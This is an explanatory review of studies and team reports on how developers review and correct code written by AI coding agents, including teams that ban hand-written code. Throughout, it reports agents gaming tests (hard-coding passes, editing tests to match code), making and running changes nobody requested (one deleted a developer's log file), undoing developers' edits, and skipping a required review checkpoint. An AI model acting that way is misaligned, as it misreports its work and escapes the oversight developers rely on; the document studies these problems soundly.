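People took longer to find errors in code they had produced with the assistant than in code they had written themselves, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Oertel and colleagues didn't separately test the difference in the share of errors found, which amounts to about a third of an error in a piece of code containing four errors.

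The gap between the second and third rows is much larger. It bears on a question Naur's examples left open, whether instructing an agent gives people any of the understanding that comes from programming. In this experiment, people who produced code with an assistant had knowledge of it much closer to an author's than to a stranger's. But the code was short enough to read in full, and participants could edit what the assistant gave them, so their understanding may not have come only from instructing it.

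Memory also helped participants find errors in code they had written themselves, but it wouldn't always help at work. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering what it looked like before, compared with 34% in the code produced with the assistant. When an agent writes a faulty tax calculation from the start, there is no correct version to remember. If it breaks a calculation that used to work, memory helps, but a reviewer would normally have a diff showing the changed lines, which the participants did not have.

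They also didn't check the code more to make up for knowing it less well. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how many people ran the program, ran the tests or used other checks. Ten participants admitted to checking the assistant's code only superficially, one of them because the tests had passed.

### Beginners who could correct code only by instruction

In one earlier experiment, people worked under something like the ban. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, asked 120 students who had taken one programming course to describe short functions in English. A language model wrote the code, and the system tested it automatically. Students could read the code and the test results but couldn't edit the code. If the code was wrong, they had to revise the description or give up.

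Students eventually succeeded on 57% of the problems, but only 24% of individual attempts worked. One student succeeded on the 32nd attempt. In 70 of the 340 problems that students abandoned, a student changed the description and got the same faulty code back. Students who had programmed outside the course wrote descriptions that were more likely to work, so knowing how to code helped even though students weren't allowed to write code themselves.

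The experiment had no comparison group that could edit the code, so it can't show how many of those failures hand edits would have prevented. It also didn't measure comprehension. The model, Codex, dates from 2021 and is far weaker than current agents. It wrote each function from scratch using the description, whereas an agent can read the faulty code, run the tests and change a single line. The success rates therefore don't reliably indicate what a professional team would experience today. But people may still see that the code is wrong and be unable to find the words that will get it changed.

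People also have to notice that the code is wrong. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 beginners on descriptions of functions and the code a language model had written for those descriptions. Half of the code was faulty. For each function, the beginners predicted three results from the description and then three from the code. They got all three right 59% of the time from the description but only 32.5% from the code, and they did significantly worse when the code was faulty.

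Of the 32 beginners, 29 gave the same answer for the code as for the description at least once, although the code did something else. Zi and colleagues had warned participants that the code might contain bugs, but they still attribute these answers to automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that the tax should be 0.59 might read the faulty line and see 0.59. The beginners may also have repeated their earlier answers when they couldn't follow the code, since 18 reported unfamiliar Python features. All the code came from a model, Code Llama, so the study didn't test whether code written by people would have been easier to follow.

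### What no experiment has tested

No known trial has randomly decided who may edit an agent's code by hand.

| Experiment | Main comparison | Could people edit the AI's code by hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | An agent or a chatbot limited to short snippets | Yes |
| Shen and Tamkin | A chat assistant or no AI | Yes |
| Qiao and colleagues | Copilot or no AI | Yes |
| Oertel and colleagues | Self-written, AI-assisted or unseen code | Yes |
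| Nguyen and colleagues | None | No |
| Zi and colleagues | Predictions from a description or from code | No, they only read it |

Such a trial would give two groups the same agent and codebase. Both groups could read the code, reject the agent's changes and give it instructions, but one group could not edit the files by hand. The interface used by Nguyen and colleagues shows that this restriction would be easy to enforce. Bans on using AI have been harder to enforce. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

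The trial would also need to measure whether people catch faults that the agent introduces, in diffs of realistic size. Oertel and colleagues planted errors by hand in single functions, and the other experiments that measured comprehension didn't test whether participants could review an agent's changes. It is therefore unknown whether the lower comprehension that Balepur and colleagues measured would lead a working team to release more defects, particularly if the team has good tests.

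Evidence about professionals is scarce too. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as the first controlled study of developers working with coding agents. Its participants regularly used assistants less autonomous than agents. Agents reduced the effort of finishing tasks, but the paper concludes that getting users to understand what the agents were doing remained a challenge. The study compared the two kinds of tool and didn't test a rule about who may edit the code.

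The six experiments in the table tested people on short tasks or on code that was new to them. Naur and Storey worried about what happens to a team's understanding over months or years, and Bainbridge about skills that fade through lack of use. Testing those claims would require following developers who have corrected the same product only through an agent for long enough to forget how it works.

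## How developers correct and review agent code in practice

The experiments lasted an hour or two at most, and people often worked on code they would never need again. The logs and interviews mostly cover developers' own projects, in some cases over months. Everyone in these studies could edit the code by hand, so none of the studies directly tests what happens when people can correct software only through an agent. They do show how often people make corrections by hand when they can, and how carefully they read an agent's changes.

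### Typing a correction or asking for one

#### Students and Google developers

*Interleaving Natural Language Prompting with Code Editing for Solving Programming Tasks* (Pădurean, Gotovos and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13,305 logged interactions from 355 students in an introductory Python course. The students described a function to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and ran its code against hidden tests. If the code failed, they could send another message or edit the code themselves. Most hand edits came after a failed run and changed a single line. The model gave one student a function that sorted part of a list but never returned the list. A second prompt produced different code with the same omission, and the student then added the missing line by hand.

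Students edited the code by hand in only about 16% of attempts at the three compulsory problems, compared with 28% of attempts at the hardest, optional problems. On the compulsory problems, students who had done well in programming tests taken without AI edited the code in 9.6% of their attempts, and the others in 21.5%. The stronger students also needed fewer messages, so they seem to have edited less because they got working code sooner. Pădurean and colleagues had no comparison group of students who could only prompt the AI, so they can't tell how many students would have failed without the editor.

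Developers at Google often edited AI-generated code by hand soon after accepting it. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) analyzed four weeks of logs from January and February 2025. The AI tool they used was much simpler than an agent. A developer selected some code, typed a short instruction, and accepted or rejected the resulting diff.

| Developer's next action in the same part of the code | After accepting the change | After rejecting it |
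|---|---|---|
| Deleted something | 32.9% | 20.1% |
| Typed something | 28.7% | 33.5% |
| Asked the tool again | 11.9% | 24.3% |

According to the first two rows, about 62% of the next actions after an accepted change were direct edits. This doesn't mean that 62% of accepted changes needed correcting, because the researchers counted only actions within ten minutes and in the same part of the code. That leaves out changes that developers accepted and didn't touch again. Some of the typing may also have been the next step of the job rather than a correction.

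When these developers did ask again, they put little effort into it. About 7% of roughly 100,000 requests repeated the previous instruction word for word, and in rare cases a developer sent the same one up to 13 times. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers weigh the work of writing a better instruction against the expected benefit. The ban would change that calculation by removing the easy alternative of editing the code by hand. Some people would presumably write clearer instructions, while others would resend the same ones.

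Some corrections are also hard to put into words. Nam and colleagues took 72 requests that had gone badly and gave a language model the code the developer had wanted, usually taken from a later version of the file. The model wrote a better instruction for each one. Even with these instructions, the tool reproduced the developer's change in only 43 cases. The tool was at fault in several of the other 29, and in a few its version was better than the developer's. But some of the 29 involved changes with no short description, such as adding dozens of imports that followed no clear pattern. A current agent could work out many of these changes from the rest of the codebase. For the others, someone working under the ban would have to dictate the code.

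#### Experienced developers working with agents

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers use agents such as Cursor and Claude Code between August and October 2025. Nine of them, all working within their own expertise, carefully reviewed every change. When they wanted a change revised, five asked the agent to do it and four did it themselves.

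Both groups gave practical reasons. One of the five wanted to "keep everything in the chat context" so that the agent would know about the correction. A developer in the group of four typed corrections to avoid explaining everything again later. The five were already choosing to work much as the ban would require. They also read every change, so developers can evidently correct code only through an agent without reviewing it carelessly, though each observation lasted only 45 minutes and the developers knew that researchers were watching.

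*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing results with and without hand-written code. In early 2025, the researchers watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues (reported bugs and requested features) in projects the developers had worked on before. The developers dropped four issues for unrelated reasons and solved 16 of the other 29.

| What the developer did | Issues solved when they did it | Issues solved when they didn't |
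|---|---|---|
| Wrote some code by hand | 11 of 14 | 5 of 15 |
| Gave the agent expert knowledge of the project | 14 of 22 | 2 of 7 |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 10 of 19 | 6 of 10 |

The first row is weaker evidence against the ban than it looks, because the developers decided for themselves when to type. A developer can finish with a small edit when the agent has nearly solved the problem, but may have nothing useful to type when it hasn't even found the bug. In 10 of the 14 issues, the only code developers wrote by hand was edits to the agent's suggestions. The second row suggests that active involvement of any kind may matter, and the ban still allows people to tell an agent what they know. Developers who broke an issue into steps solved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once.

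The researchers had told participants to use the agent for everything and to make only small changes by hand, because some people in the pilot study stopped using the agent once they started typing code themselves. This fits the claim by the ban's supporters that people in a hurry choose the quickest method. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and today's agents probably leave less unfinished work for people to complete.

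#### What 18,000 sessions show

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from public projects between February and September 2026. The developers had all installed a tool that records sessions and works out who wrote each line. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The table groups the sessions by who wrote the code that developers committed (saved to the project's history).

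| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Share of the agent's lines that developers committed | Security warnings per 1,000 new lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 25.0% | Not applicable | 0.12 |
| People and the agent | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| The agent, more than 99% | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

The share of sessions in the last row rose from under 20% in February to over 50% by the end of the period. Baumann and colleagues call these sessions "vibe coding", but they classified sessions by who wrote the code, not by whether anyone reviewed it, so many may not have been vibe coding in Willison's sense. Users objected to the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts, and about as often in these sessions as in the others.

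The 41.1% in the last row also includes sessions in which someone made small corrections by hand. If an agent writes 400 lines and a person retypes three of them, the agent has still written 99.25% of the code.

A static analyzer, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns, produced the security warnings. The warning rate was nearly four times as high when the agent wrote almost everything as when people did. But developers chose how to work, and they may have given the agent different kinds of projects, or projects they cared less about. The comparison also can't separate the effects of not typing the code and not reading it. Baumann and colleagues similarly note that the 65.0% could mean that the agent did better work in those sessions or that people checked it less.

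Sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines, compared with 5.5 minutes when people and the agent shared the work. These times leave out any coding that people did before or after the session, so they probably make the shared sessions look faster than they were.

#### Deleting more than rewriting

In the sessions with agent-written code, developers left 29.8% of the agent's lines out of their commits and typed over a much smaller share. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar habit with code completion, where a model suggests the next few lines while a person types. Its dataset, DECODE, contains 53,600 edits by 1,141 developers to suggestions from 20 models, mostly released in 2024 and early 2025. Developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes. In 36% of cases,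 the developer's own additions made up less than 5% of the final code.

People can do much of this deleting under the ban, because they can reject all or part of an agent's change without typing any code. They would lose more where they now rework the code by hand. The researchers classified 56% of the hand edits to AI-written code as changing what the code did, 14% as improving its quality, and 10% as adjusting details such as names and values.

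### Changes that nobody asked for

Zhu and colleagues' experiment with planted bugs can also be used to compare how much different models over-edit. Let `C` be the faulty program, `G` the smallest repair and `M` the model's repair. The distance `d` between two programs is the number of words and symbols someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer program.

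```text
excess = d(M, C) - d(G, C)
```

Suppose the till's tax function has 40 words and symbols, and fixing it requires changing two. If a model changes 14 without altering the length, the excess is 14/40 − 2/40, or 0.30. An excess of zero means the model changed no more than it had to.

GPT-5.5, set to reason at length, had an average excess of 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Telling GPT-5.5 to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered its excess to 0.159. The same instruction reduced the excess in all 50 combinations of model and settings that Zhu and colleagues tried, and the average share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. Neither longer reasoning nor a larger model reliably reduced over-editing.

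Errors in slice bounds, which determine what part of a list the program uses, led to the most excess editing. Models fixed these errors more often than the other types most prone to over-editing, so difficulty finding a fix doesn't explain the extra changes. Zhu and colleagues think a tiny mistake can make the surrounding code look unreliable. The models then added defensive checks, rewrote the way data passed through the function, or changed what it returned. A changed return value is the most worrying of these for a reviewer, because other parts of the program may depend on the old one. In a blind check of 100 heavily edited repairs, 82.3% of the clear cases contained unnecessary changes, and the rest were legitimate alternative fixes.

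Models may over-edit more when another model wrote the code. *CROCODIL* (2026) compared four models on pull requests in the programming language Rust and found that they changed other models' code more than their own in 14 of 16 pairings. Rewording the instructions didn't consistently help, unlike in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Further training did roughly halve one small model's edits. A team that distrusts its agent might have another company's agent make the corrections. If the result holds for larger systems, that team would gain some independence but get longer diffs.

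Agents may also undo corrections that people have typed. Liang and colleagues showed models a code suggestion and a developer's first edit to it, and asked for the finished version. In one problem the developer had only added a comment, but DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the loop around it and lost the comment. The leading models changed an average of 3.5 lines unnecessarily, and 71% of their errors involved undoing the developer's edit. The test used only 15 invented problems, and the models had to guess what the developer wanted. An agent told about a correction has less reason to remove it. Even so, this gives the ban's supporters a better argument than the comparison with code generators did, because an agent can remove a hand edit when it next works on the code, unless a test protects it.

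Problems also arose when a developer and the agent worked on the same code at the same time. Kumar and colleagues observed one developer type part of a fix while the agent was working, and the agent duplicated that part. The agent also changed code after 38% of the prompts that hadn't asked for code changes. In one case it ran tests nobody had requested, which deleted the log file the developer was reading.

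None of these studies counts the defects that repeated prompted fixes introduce. The nearest evidence is what developers said about them. One of Kumar and colleagues' participants described the agent "doubling down by adding more code" to bad code it had already written. Another thought it was better to return to an earlier version than to keep asking for fixes. Participants could rewind the conversation or reject changes, but they rewound in only 15% of the issues and rejected changes about 10% of the time, preferring to ask for improvements to what they had.

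### What repeated corrections cost a reviewer

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. One complained that whenever you ask an agent to fix something, "you have to review it again". Developers felt they had to reread all the code because the agent might have made unnecessary changes in several places.

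#### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an agent produces a change of 400 lines. The reviewer reads it and finds three mistakes, which are corrected one after another.

| How the reviewer handles the three corrections | Calculation | Lines read in all |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent and rereads everything each time | 400 + 3 × 400 | 1,600 |
| Asks the agent and reads only the 30 lines it changed each time | 400 + 3 × 30 | 490 |
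| Types three one-line corrections and checks each line | 400 + 3 × 1 | 403 |

Most of the difference comes from rereading. A reviewer who can safely skip the unchanged lines reads 1,110 fewer lines, and typing the corrections saves only another 87. Those 87 lines come from over-editing. If the agent changed one line per correction, the total would be 403 whether the reviewer or the agent made the corrections. If each correction instead changed 65 lines, as GPT-5.4's oversized repair did, the total would be 595. Sending all three corrections in one request would also cut the total from 1,600 lines to 800 for a reviewer who rereads everything.

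#### What makes it safe to read only the changes

A reviewer who has already read a 400-line change, and now reads only the 30 lines shown as new, needs to know that the agent changed nothing else. The reviewer can check this without relying on the agent by using Git to compare the new version with the one they last read. The comparison has to cover every file, including the tests. A diff against the main branch isn't enough, because it shows all 400 lines again without marking the new ones.

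The reviewer also has to rely on their first reading. If they skimmed the 400 lines or have forgotten them, the 30 new lines may look fine only because the reviewer doesn't know what the new lines affect.

Git can't show whether the unchanged lines still do the right thing. Suppose the reviewer has approved this line in the till:

```python
tax = round(sum(prices) * 0.20, 2)
```

With prices in pounds, three items at 0.99 give a tax of 0.59. Suppose the agent then fixes a fault in the receipts by storing all prices in pence. The tax line hasn't changed, so it doesn't appear in the diff. But the prices now add up to 297, and 20% of that is 59.4. The line still rounds to two decimal places, so the till no longer rounds the tax to a whole penny. To catch this, the reviewer has to remember that the tax line uses `prices`, or a test has to check the tax on that basket. The test helps only if the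 agent hasn't changed the expected result to match.

A one-line hand edit can cause the same problem. The person typing it may be more likely to notice, because they just had to find out where the price comes from, but nobody in these studies tested that. The figure of 403 also leaves out the reading needed to find the right line. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spent quite a while understanding the code because the agent had written it. If a colleague has to approve the change, they need to read it whether a person or the agent typed it.

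### Where developers put their effort

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits before the agent starts, for example by listing things it must never delete. They plan the work with it, watch it while it runs, and review what it has produced. The developers talked most about the final review. They said they rarely watched the agent closely, perhaps partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues' participants followed the agent's work live after 84% of their prompts, but they had a researcher on the call and were thinking aloud.

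Planning lets people make some corrections before there is any code to review. Several developers broke the work into pieces that they could test separately. When one developer couldn't get the agent to plan the right solution, they would write the essential part of the code and give it to the agent as a starting point. The ban would still allow this, provided the agent put the code into the files. People can therefore obey the ban with very different levels of involvement, from writing the hardest lines themselves to reading none of the code.

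Some of the developers reviewed code very thoroughly. One read and approved every line, because decisions in meetings depended on that developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Most of the developers used at least one of four shortcuts. The last column of the table applies each shortcut to the shop's till.

| Shortcut | What it assumes | How an error could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the plan instead of the code | The agent followed its plan | The plan says to round the total, but the code rounds each item |
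| Relying on tests that pass | The tests cover the cases that matter | Every test basket has one or two items |
| Skimming the code or the agent's summary | Mistakes stand out | A function called `calculate_tax` looks right from its name |
| Trusting the agent with unfamiliar technology | The agent knows better | The reviewer doesn't know how the language rounds an exact half |

Developers can read every line of an agent's code without understanding it well enough to judge it. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed all of the code and thought it "looked legit", but admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed. That is better than asking one agent twice, but both agents may make the same mistake.

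One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product was supposed to do. The shop would not have met the second condition, since nobody knew to test a basket of three items.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because people can't examine everything an agent does. The ban could make shortcuts more tempting, since every small correction produces another diff, but the observed developers took them without any ban. Kumar and colleagues' participants inspected the diff after 67% of responses that changed code and read the agent's explanation after 31%. For 23% of all prompts, their only check was watching the agent work.

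Developers also tended to check code less when they were less familiar with the task. The nine experts in Huang and colleagues' study reviewed every change, but three of the people working on unfamiliar tasks didn't necessarily read the code. They did closely watch the agent's decisions and the program's behavior, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra software. Such a veto is sensible for someone who can't judge the code, but it won't reveal a fault that has no visible effect yet.

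For *Hedwig*, a paper about an agent that learns how often to consult its user, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen named subtle bugs that get past review as a leading concern, and 12 named the erosion of their own understanding of the codebase. The survey did not measure how often either problem occurs. Most respondents still didn't want constant interruptions. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

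Agents currently leave it mostly to people to raise problems. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analyzed, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work in about half. If the user didn't notice a mistake, usually nobody would have questioned it.

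## Reports from teams that write no code by hand

The developers in those studies could always open a file and correct it themselves. Six published accounts describe people who build software without editing the code by hand. Three are about company teams that ban hand-written code, and a fourth is about an engineer who gave it up as a personal rule. Researchers wrote the other two, each about one person who left all the coding to agents.

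The companies mostly report output, such as how many changes they merged. Readers can't tell from those figures whether anyone could still find and correct a fault. The researchers' accounts are more useful for judging this because they describe in detail what went wrong.

### OpenAI's team

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI began with an empty codebase in late August 2025. OpenAI's agent, Codex, has written everything in it, including any tools Codex needed but didn't have. Lopopolo says in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, that the first month and a half went ten times slower than coding by hand.

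By February 2026, the team had grown from three engineers to seven and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The codebase had about a million lines, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built the same product by hand for comparison.

People may review a pull request but don't have to. The agent checks its own change, requests reviews from other agents, and responds to their comments until they approve it. It then often merges the change itself. Few checks can block a merge, because Lopopolo thinks mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work. Lopopolo adds that having so few blocking checks would be irresponsible on a team that produced changes more slowly.

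The reviewing agents' approval is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team told them to favor merging and leave out minor problems. The team also allowed the agent that wrote the code to postpone or reject their comments. Before that, the agent went along with the comments, and some changes were never finalized.

A person still controls what users of the team's desktop application receive. Somebody has to start each release and approve a smoke test, a quick trial of the app's main functions. The team also built a system called Symphony to manage its agents. In Symphony, a reviewer either accepts a change or sends it to "rework", which deletes the entire change and makes an agent start again after someone has asked why the first attempt went wrong.

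The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code, which agents tended to copy from one part of the codebase to another. They couldn't keep up as output grew, so they wrote their standards into the codebase and had agents look for violations and propose repairs. According to Lopopolo, a person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. A minute may be enough for routine cleanup, but it leaves little time to notice a repair that also changes what the program does.

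In the interview, Lopopolo admits to having "lost track very often" of what the code looked like. Once, a colleague replaced the program the agent used to control the app, and Lopopolo kept using the agent without knowing. The new program worked better, so nothing drew attention to it. Lopopolo later called the discovery "shocking", according to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026).

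The engineers now hold a 45-minute meeting every day to share what they know about the current state of the product. For seven people, this takes about 26 hours of working time a week. They also read a sample of the code after agents merge it. Lopopolo compares this to leading an organization of 500 people, where it wouldn't be appropriate to follow every pull request. But in a conventional organization of that size, somebody has usually written or read each change, whereas on this team perhaps nobody has.

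Tessl also reports that the team went from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week to 70. The first figure is probably a mistake, because Lopopolo's article gives 3.5 per day, and at 3.5 a week three engineers would have merged only about 230 pull requests in five months. If the figure was daily, the increase was closer to fourfold than twentyfold. Still, 70 a week is 14 every working day, and at half an hour each, an engineer would spend seven hours a day reading them.

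Lopopolo wrote in February that the team didn't know how well a codebase written entirely by agents would hold together over several years. The team was still working this way in June, but it has published no known answer. Böckeler points out that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

### Stack's company

At the end of January 2026, Stack's company, System Initiative, threw away a product it had spent years building. According to Changelog Media, the company had shrunk from 18 people to five. The five started over by building an automation tool called Swamp, and agents have written all of its code. In a talk transcribed in Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London*, Stack says that if a colleague wrote a pull request by hand, the company would delete it rather than close it and keep it on record.

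A pull request has to pass five gates before it can merge:

- a general code review
- an adversarial review, which tries to prove that the change is broken
- a review of the user's experience, for example whether commands follow a consistent pattern
- a security review of the automated build and test system
- a check of the product's "skills", written instructions that teach customers' agents to use it

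The pull request merges automatically when all five pass, and nobody has to read the code at any point. Stack showed the audience a pull request that had merged shortly before the talk. A reviewer had asked for changes, the agent had made them, and the system had accepted the result.

The company tests the finished program after merging, in a separate repository where agents have instructions to treat the tests as correct and fix the code if the two disagree. Despite these instructions, an agent could still alter a test unless its permissions prevented it.

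Stack says that these tests catch regressions (faults in things that used to work) every day, and that each one blocks releases until the team has dealt with it. This last gate is evidently useful, but every regression it catches has already passed the five gates before it. Stack doesn't say how many regressions also pass the last gate and reach customers.

The company reports that users and staff opened 295 issues over 30 days, and that it shipped 217 and closed 81 as duplicates or unwanted. (The last two numbers add up to 298, presumably because a few of the issues were older.) The median time from sorting an issue to releasing the result was 1.6 hours. AI subscriptions and automated reviews cost about $3,000 a month. Changelog Media reports 900 releases in one four-week period, or about 32 a day, which is far too many for five people to try out by hand.

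Stack finds it liberating not to care about the code. The company also wants to stop depending on the one colleague who knows how some neglected part of a system works, so it tries to give agents that knowledge. But the people involved had already spent years on a related product, and Stack had previously worked on Terraform and Pulumi, two tools for managing computer infrastructure. Their success so far doesn't show that a team without that experience could work the same way.

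By late August 2026, the company behind Swamp was Swamp Club, whose chief executive was Adam Jacob, System Initiative's founder. The company has a commercial reason to promote this way of working, because it designed Swamp for agents to operate. Tessl, which published Stack's article, also has a commercial reason, because it sells a service for reviewing agent-written code.

### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

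*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team that McCarthy, a co-founder of the access-control company StrongDM, started there in July 2025. The team has the strictest rule of the six, which forbids the people on it to write or review code.

The team got nowhere much until it added tests, and then the agents began to cheat. Suppose the software has to decide who may open a file. An agent could write this:

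```python
def may_open(user, file):
    return True
```

A function can pass a test that checks whether a manager can open the payroll file and still let in a former employee. A second test, using a former employee, would expose the problem. But an agent that can see both tests can write code that handles only those two people, and an agent that can edit the tests can change them to match its code.

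McCarthy's team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe a user carrying out a task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, explains that the agents writing the code couldn't see the scenarios. Machine-learning researchers do something similar with a holdout set, data they keep out of training to test whether a model has learned more than the examples it saw.

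The team also stopped relying on a simple pass or fail. It runs the software through the scenarios many times, and a language model judges the results. The score, which McCarthy calls satisfaction, is the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user:

```text
satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all runs
```

If 990 of 1,000 runs satisfied the user, the score would be 99% whether the other ten were unrelated slips or all showed the same former employee opening the payroll file. So for security software, somebody also has to look at which runs failed.

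The team had agents build imitations of six services that its product works with, including Slack and Google Drive, so that it can test thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing the real services. An imitation could be wrong in the same way as the product, particularly if agents built both from the same documentation. The team reduced this risk by requiring the imitations to work with widely used public software written for the real services.

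Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that hiding the scenarios isn't enough. The same kind of AI writes the code and judges the result, so the AI that judges may overlook the same fault as the AI that wrote the code. A test is useful because the person who writes it usually brings different assumptions from the person who wrote the code. The paper also predicts, as Bainbridge did, that people will lose the skill of diagnosing failures. If an intruder then got into the product, there might be nobody who knew why or how to fix it.

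The critique's other concern is responsibility. It argues that customers would have no standard for deciding whether a satisfaction score was good enough, and that the vendor's contract would probably contain the same disclaimers as for software that people had checked. The critique overstates its case by saying that no human wrote the tests, because it also describes people designing the scenarios, and it gives no example of StrongDM's product failing. But McCarthy reports no satisfaction scores or defect counts that could answer the critique, and StrongDM has published no known reply.

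Copying StrongDM's ban on code review would cost a company less than copying its tests. McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI. Willison puts this at about $20,000 a month per engineer and doubts that many businesses could afford it. A company that stopped reviewing code without paying for similar testing would have much less evidence that its software worked.

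The security company Delinea soon bought StrongDM, as Ordman (2026) announced on March 5 in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*. Two weeks later, Delinea and Yubico, a maker of physical security keys, announced a product for "AI Software Factory workflows" (Delinea and Yubico, 2026). It requires a person to approve high-risk steps with a key before an agent can take them, such as releasing software to customers. The two companies evidently see a market for human approval, but their announcement doesn't show whether StrongDM's own team added such a requirement.

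### One engineer at exe.dev

An engineer at exe.dev, a company that provides virtual machines, stopped writing code by hand in February 2026 and described the results six months later. When an agent got stuck, the engineer had to find out what it was missing instead of finishing the code themselves. They broke this rule once, writing code by hand for three minutes, and enjoyed it until they realized how much typing was left.

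Before AI, this engineer could usually point a colleague to the exact line that mattered and explain why it looked odd. The engineer admits losing some of that depth and no longer knows every system line by line. Asking agents detailed questions makes up for part of the loss. The engineer also reports shipping more than in any other six months of their career, but gives no figures.

At the busiest point, the engineer had about 20 virtual machines running agents or waiting with unfinished work. Changes arrived complete, sometimes several at a time, and the engineer had to understand each one before merging it. Reviewing agents occasionally caught real bugs. The engineer still rejected some changes that worked and had passed every review, because they would have made the product more complicated for little benefit. Colleagues at exe.dev don't review one another's code. They discuss the design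 beforehand, and whoever is responsible decides whether to merge.

The engineer made an exception for botd, a personal tool for managing these agents, and never read any of its code. In August, botd collapsed. Even modest changes meant redoing large parts of it, because of design decisions the engineer hadn't known about. The records it had collected survived because they were in an ordinary database that another agent could read.

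The same engineer followed the same ban on two kinds of project, and only the one whose code they hadn't read failed. The ban alone therefore can't explain the difference. This is only an anecdote, though, and botd may have failed for other reasons. The engineer had paid no attention to its design, and it had the hard task of controlling several companies' agents through one program.

### A grading tool and a skipped checkpoint

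*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading tool that Weber built at the University of St. Gallen without writing any code by hand. A language model proposes a score for each answer, and the teacher has to accept or change it. Weber had a background in software engineering and was the tool's only user, so she could check its work immediately. She built the first version in three working days. By July 2026, the tool had about 9,000 lines of code and 804 tests, and she had used it to grade an exam taken by 27 students.

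Nobody reviewed the code line by line. Weber approved a written specification for each change, required tests, and then tried the result on real data. On the fifth day, she also required the coding assistant to put its changes on a branch and open a pull request. Nothing enforced this step, and the assistant skipped it the same day while repairing a series of faults. On the sixth day, a guard made it impossible for the assistant to write to the main branch.

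| | Day five, before the guard | After the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes with a specification | 5 of 39 | 22 of 27 |
| Tests | Missing from eight changes to the interface | Present in 26 of 27 code changes |

The guard made a convention mandatory, so every change now had to pass the automatic tests and Weber's own trial. The improvement is large, but Weber and colleagues call the comparison anecdotal. It involves one developer and an unusually hectic day. The two columns also may not be directly comparable, because the first counts individual commits and a pull request can combine several.

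Weber and colleagues call the underlying problem the "oversight inversion". When a tool only suggests the next few lines, the developer handles each suggestion and so sees every change without extra effort. An agent can work through many steps and commit all of them before anyone looks, so people see the changes only if something makes the agent stop. Weber's own product required a teacher to approve each grade before recording it, but the process used to build the product left the equivalent step optional.

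This problem can arise without a ban on hand edits, since a developer who sometimes typed a correction could still have missed most of that day's 39 commits. But the ban removes one of the occasions when a person would have had the code open.

The most serious fault mixed up data from different exams. The program relied on every question having a unique identifier, but different exams reused identifiers. A teacher who edited a question in one exam could therefore also change another exam. Several hundred tests and an automated trial of the interface passed, and the fault was discovered only when a person used the program. Catching it with a test would have required loading two exams with matching identifiers, and nobody had thought to write such a test.

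Four other features passed every test and then failed in use. The tests had replaced the browser and the language model with mocks, simple stand-ins that always behave as expected. A real browser blocked a document preview for security reasons, and a real language model ran out of room for its answer and returned nothing. Weber recognized both causes because of her training. The researchers conclude that building software without writing code still takes technical skill.

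In another case, nobody bypassed Weber, but she followed bad advice from the assistant. She had suggested moving the scoring rules into one place, and the assistant told her that this would be over-engineering, so the rules stayed scattered across the program. When she added a second way of grading that afternoon, about 15 screens silently showed wrong or empty results.

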